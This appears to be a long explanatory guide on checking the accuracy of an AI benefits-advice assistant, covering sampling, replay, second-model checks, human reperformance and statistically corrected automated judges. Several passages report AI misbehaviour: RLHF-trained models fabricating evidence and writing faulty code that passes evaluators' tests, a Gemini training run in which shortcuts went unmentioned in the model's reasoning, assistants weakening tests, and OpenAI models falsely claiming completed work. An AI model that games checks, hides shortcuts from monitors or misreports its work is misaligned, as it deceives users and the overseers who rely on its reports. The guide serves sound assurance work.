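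*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affected people's ability to judge the outputs of two small models that are now long out of date. In the reading task, people saw the model's choice between two answers to a question about a long story, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run tests on it. After RLHF, the evaluators approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In programming, it rose by 18.3 points. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence from the stories, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read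 but still passed the evaluators' own tests.

A later check by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the cause. They examined the code and found that the training process had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all. The trained model therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly, and could improve only by making its answers more convincing. When the researchers fixed these problems in one version of the reading task and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the effect disappeared. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming task. They still consider the risk plausible, and accept that training on users' reactions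 has led real products to mislead people.

The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models. Its measurements of people are more useful to an assurer, because they don't depend on how the models became persuasive. Evaluators who had three minutes accepted 41% of the wrong answers even before the extra training. Reviewers of the October answers should have enough time to consult the regulations, and should decide from the record whether each statement is true before they read the assistant's argument for it.

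### The system's own explanation

A practitioner could also ask the assistant how it reached its answer, or read the reasoning that many models write before they reply. Either may point reviewers to the right regulation. But the model produces these explanations in the same way as the answer, and they may leave out what the model actually did.

A training error at Google shows how this can happen. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of satisfying the automatic grader without properly doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while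 signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

This was one small run that did not produce a released model. Google also had to infer the unmentioned shortcuts from features of the solutions, so the percentages are estimates. But the model left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned even at the start of training, and the practitioner will rarely know what pressures shaped the reasoning of the model behind the benefits assistant.

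If an AI system's written reasoning includes "I can't find the deadline, so I'll say a month", reviewers have a good reason to look closely at that answer and to search the log for similar ones. They learn very little if the reasoning contains no such admission.

### What unresolved answers cost

The 15 unresolved answers in the October sample could raise the upper bound on the rate of materially misleading answers from about 1.25% to about 5%. The lower bound is based on the two material errors alone. The higher one would apply if all 15 unresolved answers were also materially misleading, which would make 17 errors, or 3.4% of the sample. The practitioner can't tell where between 2 and 17 the true number of errors in the sample falls.

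More sampling does not close the gap. If reviewers graded 5,000 answers and the proportions stayed the same, they would find 20 material errors and leave 150 answers unresolved, and the worst-case upper bound would still be about 3.9%. Grading all 200,000 would eliminate sampling error but leave 800 answers known to be materially misleading and 6,000 unresolved. The true total could then be anything from 800 to 6,800, a range that includes the 2,000 at which Claim 1 fails.

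The unresolved answers probably mislead people more often than the others, because unusual questions are difficult for the assistant as well as for the reviewers. Leaving them out and reporting 2 errors in 485, or 0.41%, would therefore probably understate the error rate. If just three of the 15 unresolved answers were materially misleading, the observed rate would be 5 in 500, or 1%.

The cautious rule is to count every unresolved answer as an error when testing the claim, and to report the best and worst cases together. Under this rule, an operator gains nothing by persuading reviewers that a bad answer is merely debatable. It is a strict test for Claim 2, though, because the 15 misleading answers and the 15 unresolved ones total 6%, which is over the 5% limit before any allowance for sampling error.

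Reviewers can narrow the gap only by settling more answers, and how they do that depends on why they got stuck. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) points out that many items may have no single correct label, because the item or the criteria are ambiguous or because raters disagree on principle. Suppose that six of the 15 unsettled answers from October depended on a fact the claimant never gave, such as whether she lives with a partner. Reviewers can't tell whether she qualifies, but they can check whether the answer told her that it depended on this fact. Another five depended on an unclear definition. The practitioner can clarify it, provided that reviewers then regrade the whole sample under the new wording. For the last four, the practitioner could ask the benefits office how it applies the rule.

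If this work settled 12 of the 15 and one of them proved materially misleading, there would be three material errors and three unresolved answers. The worst case would fall to 1.2%, with an upper bound of about 2.4%. That still does not support Claim 1, and no sample size will support it while errors and unresolved answers together make up 1% or more. If the operator narrows its claim to exclude the kinds of question that reviewers can't settle, the practitioner has to draw a new sample, because otherwise the operator would be removing answers that had already counted against the claim.

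### Questions with no agreed answer

Reviewers cannot settle some questions, however long they work on them. Suppose a tenant rents a room from her brother and asks whether she can get rent support. Two tribunals have disagreed on whether people in her position can claim, and no higher court has decided the point. Reviewers who try to label "yes" or "no" as the true answer will only repeat the tribunals' disagreement.

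Reviewers can instead test whether the assistant represented the dispute fairly. A sound answer would tell the tenant that tribunals have disagreed, that the benefits office currently refuses such claims and that another tenant won on appeal. Reviewers can check each statement against the tribunals' decisions and the office's guidance. A flat "no" would be misleading under the existing definition, because it would leave her with the false belief that the law is settled.

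The BBC and EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* includes tests of this kind. It lists several separate failures, including leaving out a significant viewpoint, failing to signal that something is an opinion, and attributing an opinion to the wrong person. Its criteria also include conveying how certain a statement is. One question in the BBC and EBU's study was whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and journalists could find errors in the answers without settling that question. Perplexity told the Georgian broadcaster that, according to a Georgian news site, Musk had not made one, but the site had no information on the subject. Copilot implied that the public reaction had led to Musk's resignation as an adviser to Donald Trump, but there was no evidence that it had.

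People may disagree about a test of fairness because someone has to decide which positions deserve a mention. Giving two positions equal space is misleading if nine out of ten tribunals have taken the same side. One remedy is to ask a welfare rights adviser and a benefits official each to write a short account of their own side's position, and to fail any answer that contradicts either account. The operator may also be tempted to call a question contested whenever the assistant gets it wrong, so reviewers should require evidence of the dispute that predates the answer, such as conflicting decisions. They should not treat their own disagreement as proof of a dispute.

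The practitioner should report separately how many answers reviewers judged in this way. An official who reads that an answer was sound will assume the claimant learned from it whether she qualified, when she may have learned only that nobody yet knows.

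## Redoing the work to check an output

Reviewers reperform the assistant's work when they decide what a sound reply should contain before reading its reply, and then compare the two. People also use "reperforming" for three other procedures, and a match means something different in each. Suppose the tenant in the invented example earns £110 a week, and the rules reduce the £90 maximum by 50p for every pound she earns. The assistant told her she would probably get about £35 a week. A checker could test that figure in four ways.

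| Procedure | What the checker does | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Puts her question to version 4.1 of the assistant again | The system gives this answer repeatedly |
| Second model | Gives her question and the regulations to a different AI model | Two models reach the same answer, perhaps by the same mistake |
| Human redoing | Asks a benefits adviser to work out the award from the regulations | A qualified person reads the rules the same way |
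| Mechanical repetition | Recalculates £90 − 0.5 × £110 | The arithmetic is right, if £110 was the right figure to use |

### Replaying the same system

To replay an October answer, the practitioner needs the exact model version, the operator's instructions, the tenant's messages, the passages of the benefit rules that the search returned, the settings, and the results from any tools, such as a benefits calculator. The practitioner also needs the date, because without it the assistant can't work out that the tenant has nine days left to apply. If any of these is missing, the practitioner can't tell whether a different answer comes from the system or from the gap in the log. The model's supplier may also have withdrawn the old version.

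Researchers run into the same problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Nobody had recorded the exact model versions or the times of the runs, so Ding could not confirm that everyone had tested the same system and had to repeat part of the study with a recorded version. The FRC suggests a rule that AI tools record their current state, goal and key intermediate outputs. The rule is meant to keep multi-step tools on task, but the record would also help someone replay the work step by step.

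Even with a complete record, rerunning the model may not produce the same words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks among the likely ones. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the outputs usually differ anyway.

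Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes to 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes to 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds the numbers inside the model. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. The tenant's answer could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service then, a number that would not be in her conversation log.

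Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change slowed the system. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds without the change and 42 seconds with it, or 55 seconds before some optimization. Different hardware or software can still change the results.

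An operator that rents its model from a supplier usually can't make this change itself. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true. The practitioner should therefore compare what two answers would lead a claimant to believe, not their wording.

Replay can still help check the log. If the log records that the assistant gave a savings limit of £10,000, but twenty replays with the same documents all give £8,000, the practitioner should ask whether someone has edited the log. The practitioner can also use replay to look for the cause of an error, by correcting one document, running the question again and seeing whether the answer changes.

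Redoing the work can't show that an answer is true. If the operator's file still contains the old £8,000 savings limit, a thousand replays will probably give the same wrong answer.

Ding found many repeated errors of this kind. Participants asked GPT-4.1 difficult four-option science questions, 50 times each. In 77% of the results, at least 80% of the 50 attempts gave the same answer, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. On several questions, everyone who ran them got the same wrong answer on every attempt. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, the questions were chosen for their difficulty, and a few may have had faulty answer keys, so the 48% is weak evidence about error rates in benefits advice. But the results show that a system can be very consistent and often wrong.

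The consistency also depended partly on how the question was laid out. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini chose the same answer every time, wherever it appeared, for only 35% of them. Rewording the tenant's question is therefore a harder test than repeating it exactly. Answers that change between replays deserve a closer look, because accuracy tended to rise with consistency in Ding's data, though only weakly.

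### Asking a different model

The FRC suggests having one model review another's work, or having several attempt the same task, because different models may have different abilities and biases. This helps more if the models make different mistakes.

Different language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

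One pair of models, one sold by Google and the other by the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. A practitioner who buys a second product may therefore not be getting an independent model.

Bad answer keys may partly explain the finding about accurate models. Strong models miss few questions, and many of their apparent failures may be faults in the test, as with the physics tests described earlier. If several strong models give the same correct answer and the key is wrong, they will appear to share an error.

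*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to benefits advice, using 305 multiple-choice questions and 15 models without internet access. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The strongest models tended to answer alike whichever company made them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

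All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so a unanimous answer could have been wrong up to 5% of the time. A unanimous answer is therefore fairly good evidence for an ordinary user, but not for an operator that claims an error rate below 1%. Some of the shared failures came from the test itself, since one of the five questions was about a document the models had not seen and another was on a point that divides legal opinion.

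A formula shows how shared errors reduce the value of agreement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models are both wrong as:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions and a second model is wrong on 5% of them.

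| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 5.3% |

If the errors are independent, agreement cuts the error rate from 10% to 0.6%. With a correlation of 0.3, it cuts the rate only to 2.7%. At the maximum correlation, the assistant makes every mistake the second model makes, so an answer that both give is no more reliable than the second model's answer alone.

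Choosing a model from a different family doesn't solve this. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, and read the judgments from the models' internal activity as well as their written verdicts. With one method of reading that activity, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. For the written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. All 15 models were open-weight, and the leading commercial models might do better.

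The researchers also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the truth. The checker separately asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A practitioner could do the same with "a tenant with £9,000 in savings can claim" and "a tenant with £9,000 in savings cannot claim". But if both models applied the mistaken £8,000 limit, they would reject the first claim and accept the second. The check would miss their error because these answers don't contradict each other.

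Adding more models helps less than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI models that judged the same items. By the formula for clustered samples, nine such models are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have got those right. This was about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so someone who has measured those correlations may still underestimate how often all the models fail together.

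Disagreement is more useful than agreement, because on a yes-or-no question it means one of the models is wrong. With a correlation of 0.3, the second model in the example would disagree with the assistant on about three-quarters of the assistant's errors. Reviewers could start with the answers where the models disagree, but they would also need to check a random sample of the answers where they agree to estimate how many errors remain, as they would when correcting any automated judge's labels. The second model should work from the regulations and not the operator's file, so that a wrong savings limit in the file doesn't mislead both systems. It also shouldn't see the assistant's answer before giving its own.

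### Having a person redo the task

In an example from the FRC, an imaginary audit firm uses an AI tool to summarise the minutes of a client's board meetings. Auditors read minutes for signs of risk, such as a dispute with a large customer. The tool divides the minutes into numbered sections, summarises each meeting, identifies themes across the year and combines the results. It cites the section that each point is based on. The firm tests the tool before use and trains its staff to expect mistakes in fluent text.

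The auditor still has to read the minutes, because the citations make it easy to check what the summary includes but not to find what it leaves out. If the tool missed the customer dispute, the auditor could follow every citation and find nothing wrong. The firm also requires the auditor to look more closely at the cited sections when a point affects the risk assessment or conflicts with what the auditor already knew about the client.

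The tool therefore saves less time than its makers might hope, but it helps the auditor concentrate on the important passages and may pick up something they would have missed. The firm considered whether a more complex tool could make reading the minutes unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough. It decided that having someone read the minutes was a more efficient way to get the confidence it needed.

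Reading a year's board minutes might take an afternoon, but other tasks take much longer. Suppose that 450 of the 500 sampled October answers concern common questions and take ten minutes each to check, while the other 50 are unusual and take an hour each to work out from the regulations. One reviewer would need 75 hours for the common questions and 50 for the unusual ones, so two independent reviewers would need 250 hours. Skipping the unusual answers would save money, but the assistant is probably more likely to get those wrong. Manrique and colleagues had 11,055 free-text answers from 15 models, so they used AI models to score them all and had legal experts check a subset.

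The FRC also gives an example in which a tool picks out contracts with a higher risk of misstated revenue. The auditor tests those contracts, but nobody goes through every contract to check how the tool classified it. Instead, the firm relies on its other audit work and on the tool's results in testing. This saves more time, but a risky contract that the tool misses gets less attention.

When a person's result differs from the system's, the person may be wrong. For instance, the adviser might forget that the rules count earnings after tax. The practitioner should trace the difference to the regulation or the tenant's own figures before recording an error.

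### When nobody can redo the task

When a task is too long to repeat in full, people can check the output by redoing a random sample of the work. Suppose an AI system reads 40,000 appeal decisions and reports that tenants who rent from relatives won 60% of their cases. Two lawyers could draw 200 of those tenants' cases at random, classify the outcomes themselves and compare their figure with the system's. If the tenants won 45% of the 200, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, the reported 60% is almost certainly wrong. The lawyers should also look for relevant cases that the system missed, because a sample drawn from the cases it counted won't include them.

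Other tasks are hard to do but easy to check. A manager might take days to write a rota for 200 staff that gives everyone two days off a week and covers every shift. If an AI system produces one, a short program can check both conditions in seconds, and nobody has to write a second rota.

The hardest outputs to check are those that require judgement the practitioner's team lacks. The FRC notes that reviewers must be competent to spot likely deficiencies, which sometimes calls for a specialist. An unqualified person who redoes the task provides little evidence, because a match may only reflect a shared mistake and a mismatch may be their own error. If the practitioner can't find a specialist, the affected answers stay unresolved and count as errors under the cautious rule. Agreement from a second AI model doesn't resolve them, since nobody on the team could tell whether both models had made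 the same mistake.

### Claims about the system's own work

Reperformance works best when an AI system makes a claim about what it has just done. Suppose a coding assistant writes, "I ran the tests and all 42 passed." Software tests are small programs that check whether other software behaves as expected. The practitioner can look in the log for the command that ran the tests, then run them again on the same version of the code. This takes minutes and needs no expert opinion.

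Checking the log and rerunning the tests are both worthwhile. If the log contains no command to run the tests, the assistant's statement was false even if all 42 tests pass today. If the log records a pass but the tests now fail, the cause may be a software update since then. The practitioner should also compare the test files with earlier copies, because an assistant can make a test pass by weakening it. Even if all 42 tests pass, they may not cover the feature the customer cares about.

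OpenAI measured false claims of this kind in two evaluations before it released GPT-6 Astra. The first gave models coding tasks and counted how often their final response misrepresented the work, for example by falsely claiming to have completed an action, verified a result, used a tool or left something running in the background. The second gave them tasks that would normally require a search, but made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final response didn't mention this. An answer from memory might still be correct, but the reader would probably assume it was up to date.

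In both evaluations, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 models misled more often than the GPT-6 models at the highest reasoning setting. Later in September 2026, OpenAI added results for Sol and Luna, two of its other models, from slightly updated versions of the tests.

| Older model compared with newer | Misreported coding work | Didn't mention the missing search tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 4 times as often | 10 times as often |
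| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol (updated tests) | nearly 8 times | nearly 16 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna (updated tests) | more than 3 times | nearly 3 times |

These ratios are good evidence of improvement on the tests, but an assurer can't turn them into an error rate for ordinary use. A fourfold drop could be from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%. OpenAI also chose the coding tasks because they tended to provoke dishonesty, and ran both evaluations without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent it.

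An operator can use its logs to measure how often its assistant falsely claims to have checked something, and a program can do most of the comparison, so the operator doesn't have to rely on a sample. Suppose a program finds 30,000 October answers in which a benefits assistant said it had checked the current rules, and the search log has no successful search for 240 of them. Those 240 claims were false, even if the advice was right. The count has no sampling error, but the program may have missed claims worded in unusual ways, so a reviewer should read some of the answers it didn't select. The log shows a successful search for each of the other 29,760, but someone still has to check whether the assistant found the right rule and applied it correctly.

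## Using automated judges and correcting for their errors

People would need about 1,700 hours to grade 10,000 of the October answers. A judge model, an AI model that labels another system's outputs as acceptable or not, can grade them in hours at far lower cost. Researchers often use such judges but rarely check them. Ilia and Aziz found that 61 of 67 papers on uncertainty in language models used automated methods to decide which answers were correct, and only 14 of those 61 compared the methods with human judgements.

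Automated judges miss some misleading answers and flag some sound ones, so the share of answers they flag can differ from the share that are misleading. Practitioners can correct for both kinds of mistake, but they need human labels to do it, and when misleading answers are rare, the judge may save little human work.

### From the flag rate to the error rate

A judge's detection rate is the share of misleading answers it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound answers it flags. Suppose a judge with a detection rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 5% checks 10,000 answers, of which 250 are misleading. It flags about 212 of the misleading answers and about 488 of the sound ones. These 700 flagged answers are 7% of the total, nearly three times the true rate of 2.5%, and about 70% of them are false alarms.

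In general, the flag rate is the true rate times the detection rate, plus the share of sound answers times the false alarm rate. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The corrected rate here is (7% − 5%) ÷ (85% − 5%), or 2.5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

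The estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. It falls to zero if that rate is really 7% and rises to 4.9% if it is 3%. A practitioner who knows the rate only to within two percentage points therefore can't tell a perfect assistant from one that barely meets Claim 2.

The correction requires knowing how often a judge misses errors and how often it raises false alarms, not just how often it agrees with people. OpenAI's reviewers agreed with the judge behind its GPT-5 error rates on 75% of claims, but that figure combines the two kinds of mistake. A judge that never flagged anything would be correct on 97.5% of the October answers, while the judge in the example is correct on only 95%.

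### Testing the 5% claim

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a test of whether a system's failure rate is below a stated limit. Suppose reviewers who haven't seen the judge's verdicts label a calibration set of 500 answers, 50 as misleading and 450 as sound. The judge then flags about 85% of the misleading answers and 5% of the sound ones. It also flags 7% of 10,000 other October answers.

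The practitioner first converts the 5% limit in Claim 2 into a flag rate, called the adjusted threshold. If exactly 5% of answers were misleading, the judge would flag 5% × 85% + 95% × 5% = 9% of all answers, so the adjusted threshold is 9%.

A flag rate slightly under 9% could be luck, so the practitioner sets a lower critical value that allows for three sources of chance error. With a for the adjusted threshold, t for the tolerable rate, D and F for the detection and false alarm rates, N for the number of judged answers, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of misleading and sound calibration answers, the variance is:

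a(1 − a) ÷ N + t² × D(1 − D) ÷ m₁ + (1 − t)² × F(1 − F) ÷ m₀

| Source of chance error | Variance (millionths) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which 10,000 answers the judge read | 8 | 7% |
| Detection rate, from 50 misleading answers | 6 | 6% |
| False alarm rate, from 450 sound answers | 95 | 87% |

The square root of the total is about 1.05 percentage points. For 95% one-sided confidence, the practitioner subtracts 1.645 times this from 9%, which gives a critical value of about 7.3%. The flag rate of 7% is just below this value, so it passes. The corresponding upper bound on the share of misleading answers is about 4.6%.

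Having the judge read more answers barely helps, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from calibration. If it read all 200,000, the critical value would rise only from 7.28% to 7.34%. Using four times as many calibration answers of each kind would raise it to about 8.0%, but people would have to label them.

The pass also assumes that the reviewers' labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels contain errors, calibration measures how well the judge agrees with the reviewers rather than how often it is right. The working threshold for Claim 2 is 3.5%, which allows for errors that reviewers miss. At that threshold, the critical value falls to about 6.1%, so a flag rate of 7% fails. Statisticians can correct for reviewers' errors if they know how common those errors are and the judge's errors are independent of them. That independence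 is doubtful when errors in the outputs are well disguised, because they can fool both the reviewers and the judge.

An automated judge also cannot settle the answers that reviewers could not resolve. It will give verdicts on them, but nobody can check whether those verdicts are right. If 3% of October answers are unresolved, as in the sample of 500, the cautious rule raises the estimate from 2.5% to as much as 5.5%, which is over the limit.

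### Why rare errors are a problem

The test assumes that the judged answers are a random sample of the population, that the calibration answers come independently from the same population, and that the practitioner uses the same judge and instructions for both. Feng and colleagues add that practitioners should not use the calibration set to choose the judge. If a practitioner tries five sets of instructions and keeps the one that scores best on those 500 answers, the judge's error rates will look lower than they are.

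If 2.5% of answers are misleading, reviewers would have to grade a random calibration set of about 2,000 answers to find 50 misleading ones. In a random set of 500, they would find about 12 or 13. If the judge caught 11 of 13, its detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 98%, and the estimate of the true rate would fall from 4% to 2.2% across that range.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction works even if the calibration set has a different mix of misleading and sound answers from the population, as long as the judge's error rate on each type is the same in both. An evaluator can therefore collect extra misleading answers on purpose. For 500 calibration labels, their rule gives a best split in this case of about 58 misleading and 442 sound answers, close to the split in the example.

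Typical misleading answers are hard to find. If the practitioner takes them from the judge's own flags, the detection rate will be 100% by construction. Answers that claimants complained about may be unusually easy to spot. Reviewers could instead grade random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers and weight the results, but missed errors are rare. In the example, about 38 of the 9,300 answers that the judge passed are misleading. If reviewers graded 300 of those 9,300, the estimated detection rate would be 87% if they found one error and 70% if they found three.

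Using the judge makes Claim 1 harder to support. If the judge has the same error rates for material errors, the adjusted threshold for a 1% limit is 5.8% and the critical value is about 4.1%. Even a perfect assistant would fail, because the judge would wrongly flag about 5% of its answers. To give a perfect assistant an even chance of passing, the practitioner would need about 2,600 sound calibration answers. Without a judge, 299 clean answers graded by people would support the claim.

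Feng and colleagues prove a condition under which using a judge gives a good system a better chance of passing than using the human labels alone, assuming those labels come from a random sample. With a true rate of 2.5%, a limit of 5% and a detection rate of 85%, the judge's false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.5% to meet this condition, which is a tenth of the example judge's rate.

Real judges often fail to meet similar conditions. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

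*Noisy but Valid* also offers a weaker guarantee than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the method controls false passes for samples of any finite size, but the theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for very small calibration sets and rare failures. Their main simulation used a limit of 25%, far above any limit the benefits operator would claim.

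### How much human work a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, is another way to combine a few human labels with many automated ones. It corrects for the judge's average error without separate estimates of the detection and false alarm rates. Suppose reviewers grade 500 randomly chosen October answers and find 15 misleading, or 3%. The judge flags 36 of the same 500, or 7.2%, so it overstates the rate by 4.2 percentage points. The judge also flags 7% of 10,000 other answers. Subtracting 4.2 points from that gives an estimate of 2.8%.

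This simple version would actually be less precise than the reviewers' 3% on its own. The judge raises so many false alarms that its average error is harder to estimate than the error rate itself. Newer versions therefore give the judge less weight:

estimate = reviewers' rate + w × (flag rate on the large sample − flag rate on the reviewers' sample)

The best value of w here is about 0.3, which gives 3% + 0.3 × (7% − 7.2%), or 2.94%. The judge barely changes the estimate, but with the best weight it can't make the estimate less precise. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, PPI typically did better than their own test. They defend their test as a way to see how a judge fails and to choose a better judge.

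PPI needs the labelled answers to have the same mix of misleading and sound answers as the population. If the practitioner applied the simple version to the calibration set of 50 misleading and 450 sound answers, the estimate would be 4% instead of 2.5%. Lee and colleagues show this bias in simulations, where the Rogan and Gladen correction remained accurate.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what any such method can save. They consider methods that are unbiased, meaning right on average, and that use randomly chosen human labels. No method of this kind can beat PPI with the best weight. Its benefit depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and each human label can do the work of at most this many:

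1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

If the judge is right no more often than the system it is judging, ρ² is at most one half, so each human label can count for at most two labels. For example, suppose the assistant misleads in 25 answers out of 1,000 and the judge makes at least 25 mistakes. Even if the judge catches all 25 misleading answers, its mistakes must then all be false alarms, so at least half its flags are wrong.

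The example judge makes about 525 mistakes in 10,000 answers, compared with the assistant's 250, so the limit applies. The actual benefit is smaller than the limit. Because ρ² is about 0.24, each human label is worth about 1.3 labels when combined with the judge's, so 500 human labels are worth at most about 660.

Dorner and colleagues found the same pattern on two benchmarks, one of multiple-choice questions and one of chatbot conversations. The factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models people use.

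If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the assistant, the limit rises, and one label can count for up to four. A judge can also do much better when checking an answer is easier than producing it, most clearly when it compares the answer with a key.

### Judging with and without an answer key

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much a key helps. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as how many papers met a condition or what the median result was. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Six versions of a question-answering system, all built on the small open model Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, of which only 20.4% were correct. Three judges then graded the answers under three conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 was the strongest:

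| What Claude Opus 5.5 had besides the question and answer | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer key | 99.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| The material the system had retrieved | 86.1% | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Nothing | 84.9% | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |

For comparison, a judge that rejected every answer would have been right 79.6% of the time. The retrieved material hardly helped, since it contained at most eight passages, which can't confirm a median that depends on hundreds of papers. With that material, Claude still reported an accuracy of 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, because it happened to wrongly accept about as many answers as it wrongly rejected. A practitioner who checked only the overall accuracy figure would have thought the judge was accurate.

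The loss also occurs in subjects other than solar cells. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites another benchmark on which withholding the reference answer lowered judges' accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points.

Claude's errors also depended on which system had written the answer. Without an answer key, Claude accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the version that could query the database directly, compared with 6% to 11% for the versions that only searched text. It estimated the database version's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%.

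Correcting for average error rates would have made this worse. Across all six versions, Claude without a key had a detection rate of 88.9% and a false alarm rate of 30.7%. It flagged 33.6% of the database version's answers. The correction therefore gives an error rate of (33.6% − 30.7%) ÷ (88.9% − 30.7%), or 5%, when the true rate was 47.4%.

There is strong evidence for calibrating a judge on the system under test. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can't in general be carried from one AI agent to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that anyone who shares calibration data between models justify doing so and report the judge's error rates with confidence intervals. The benefits practitioner should therefore calibrate the judge on October answers from version 4.1, not on labels left over from version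 4.0.

A judge may also be more accurate on some of a system's topics than on others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that allows the judge's error rates to vary between strata. The practitioner could calibrate the judge separately for deadline answers and for the rest, but each group would need its own labels.

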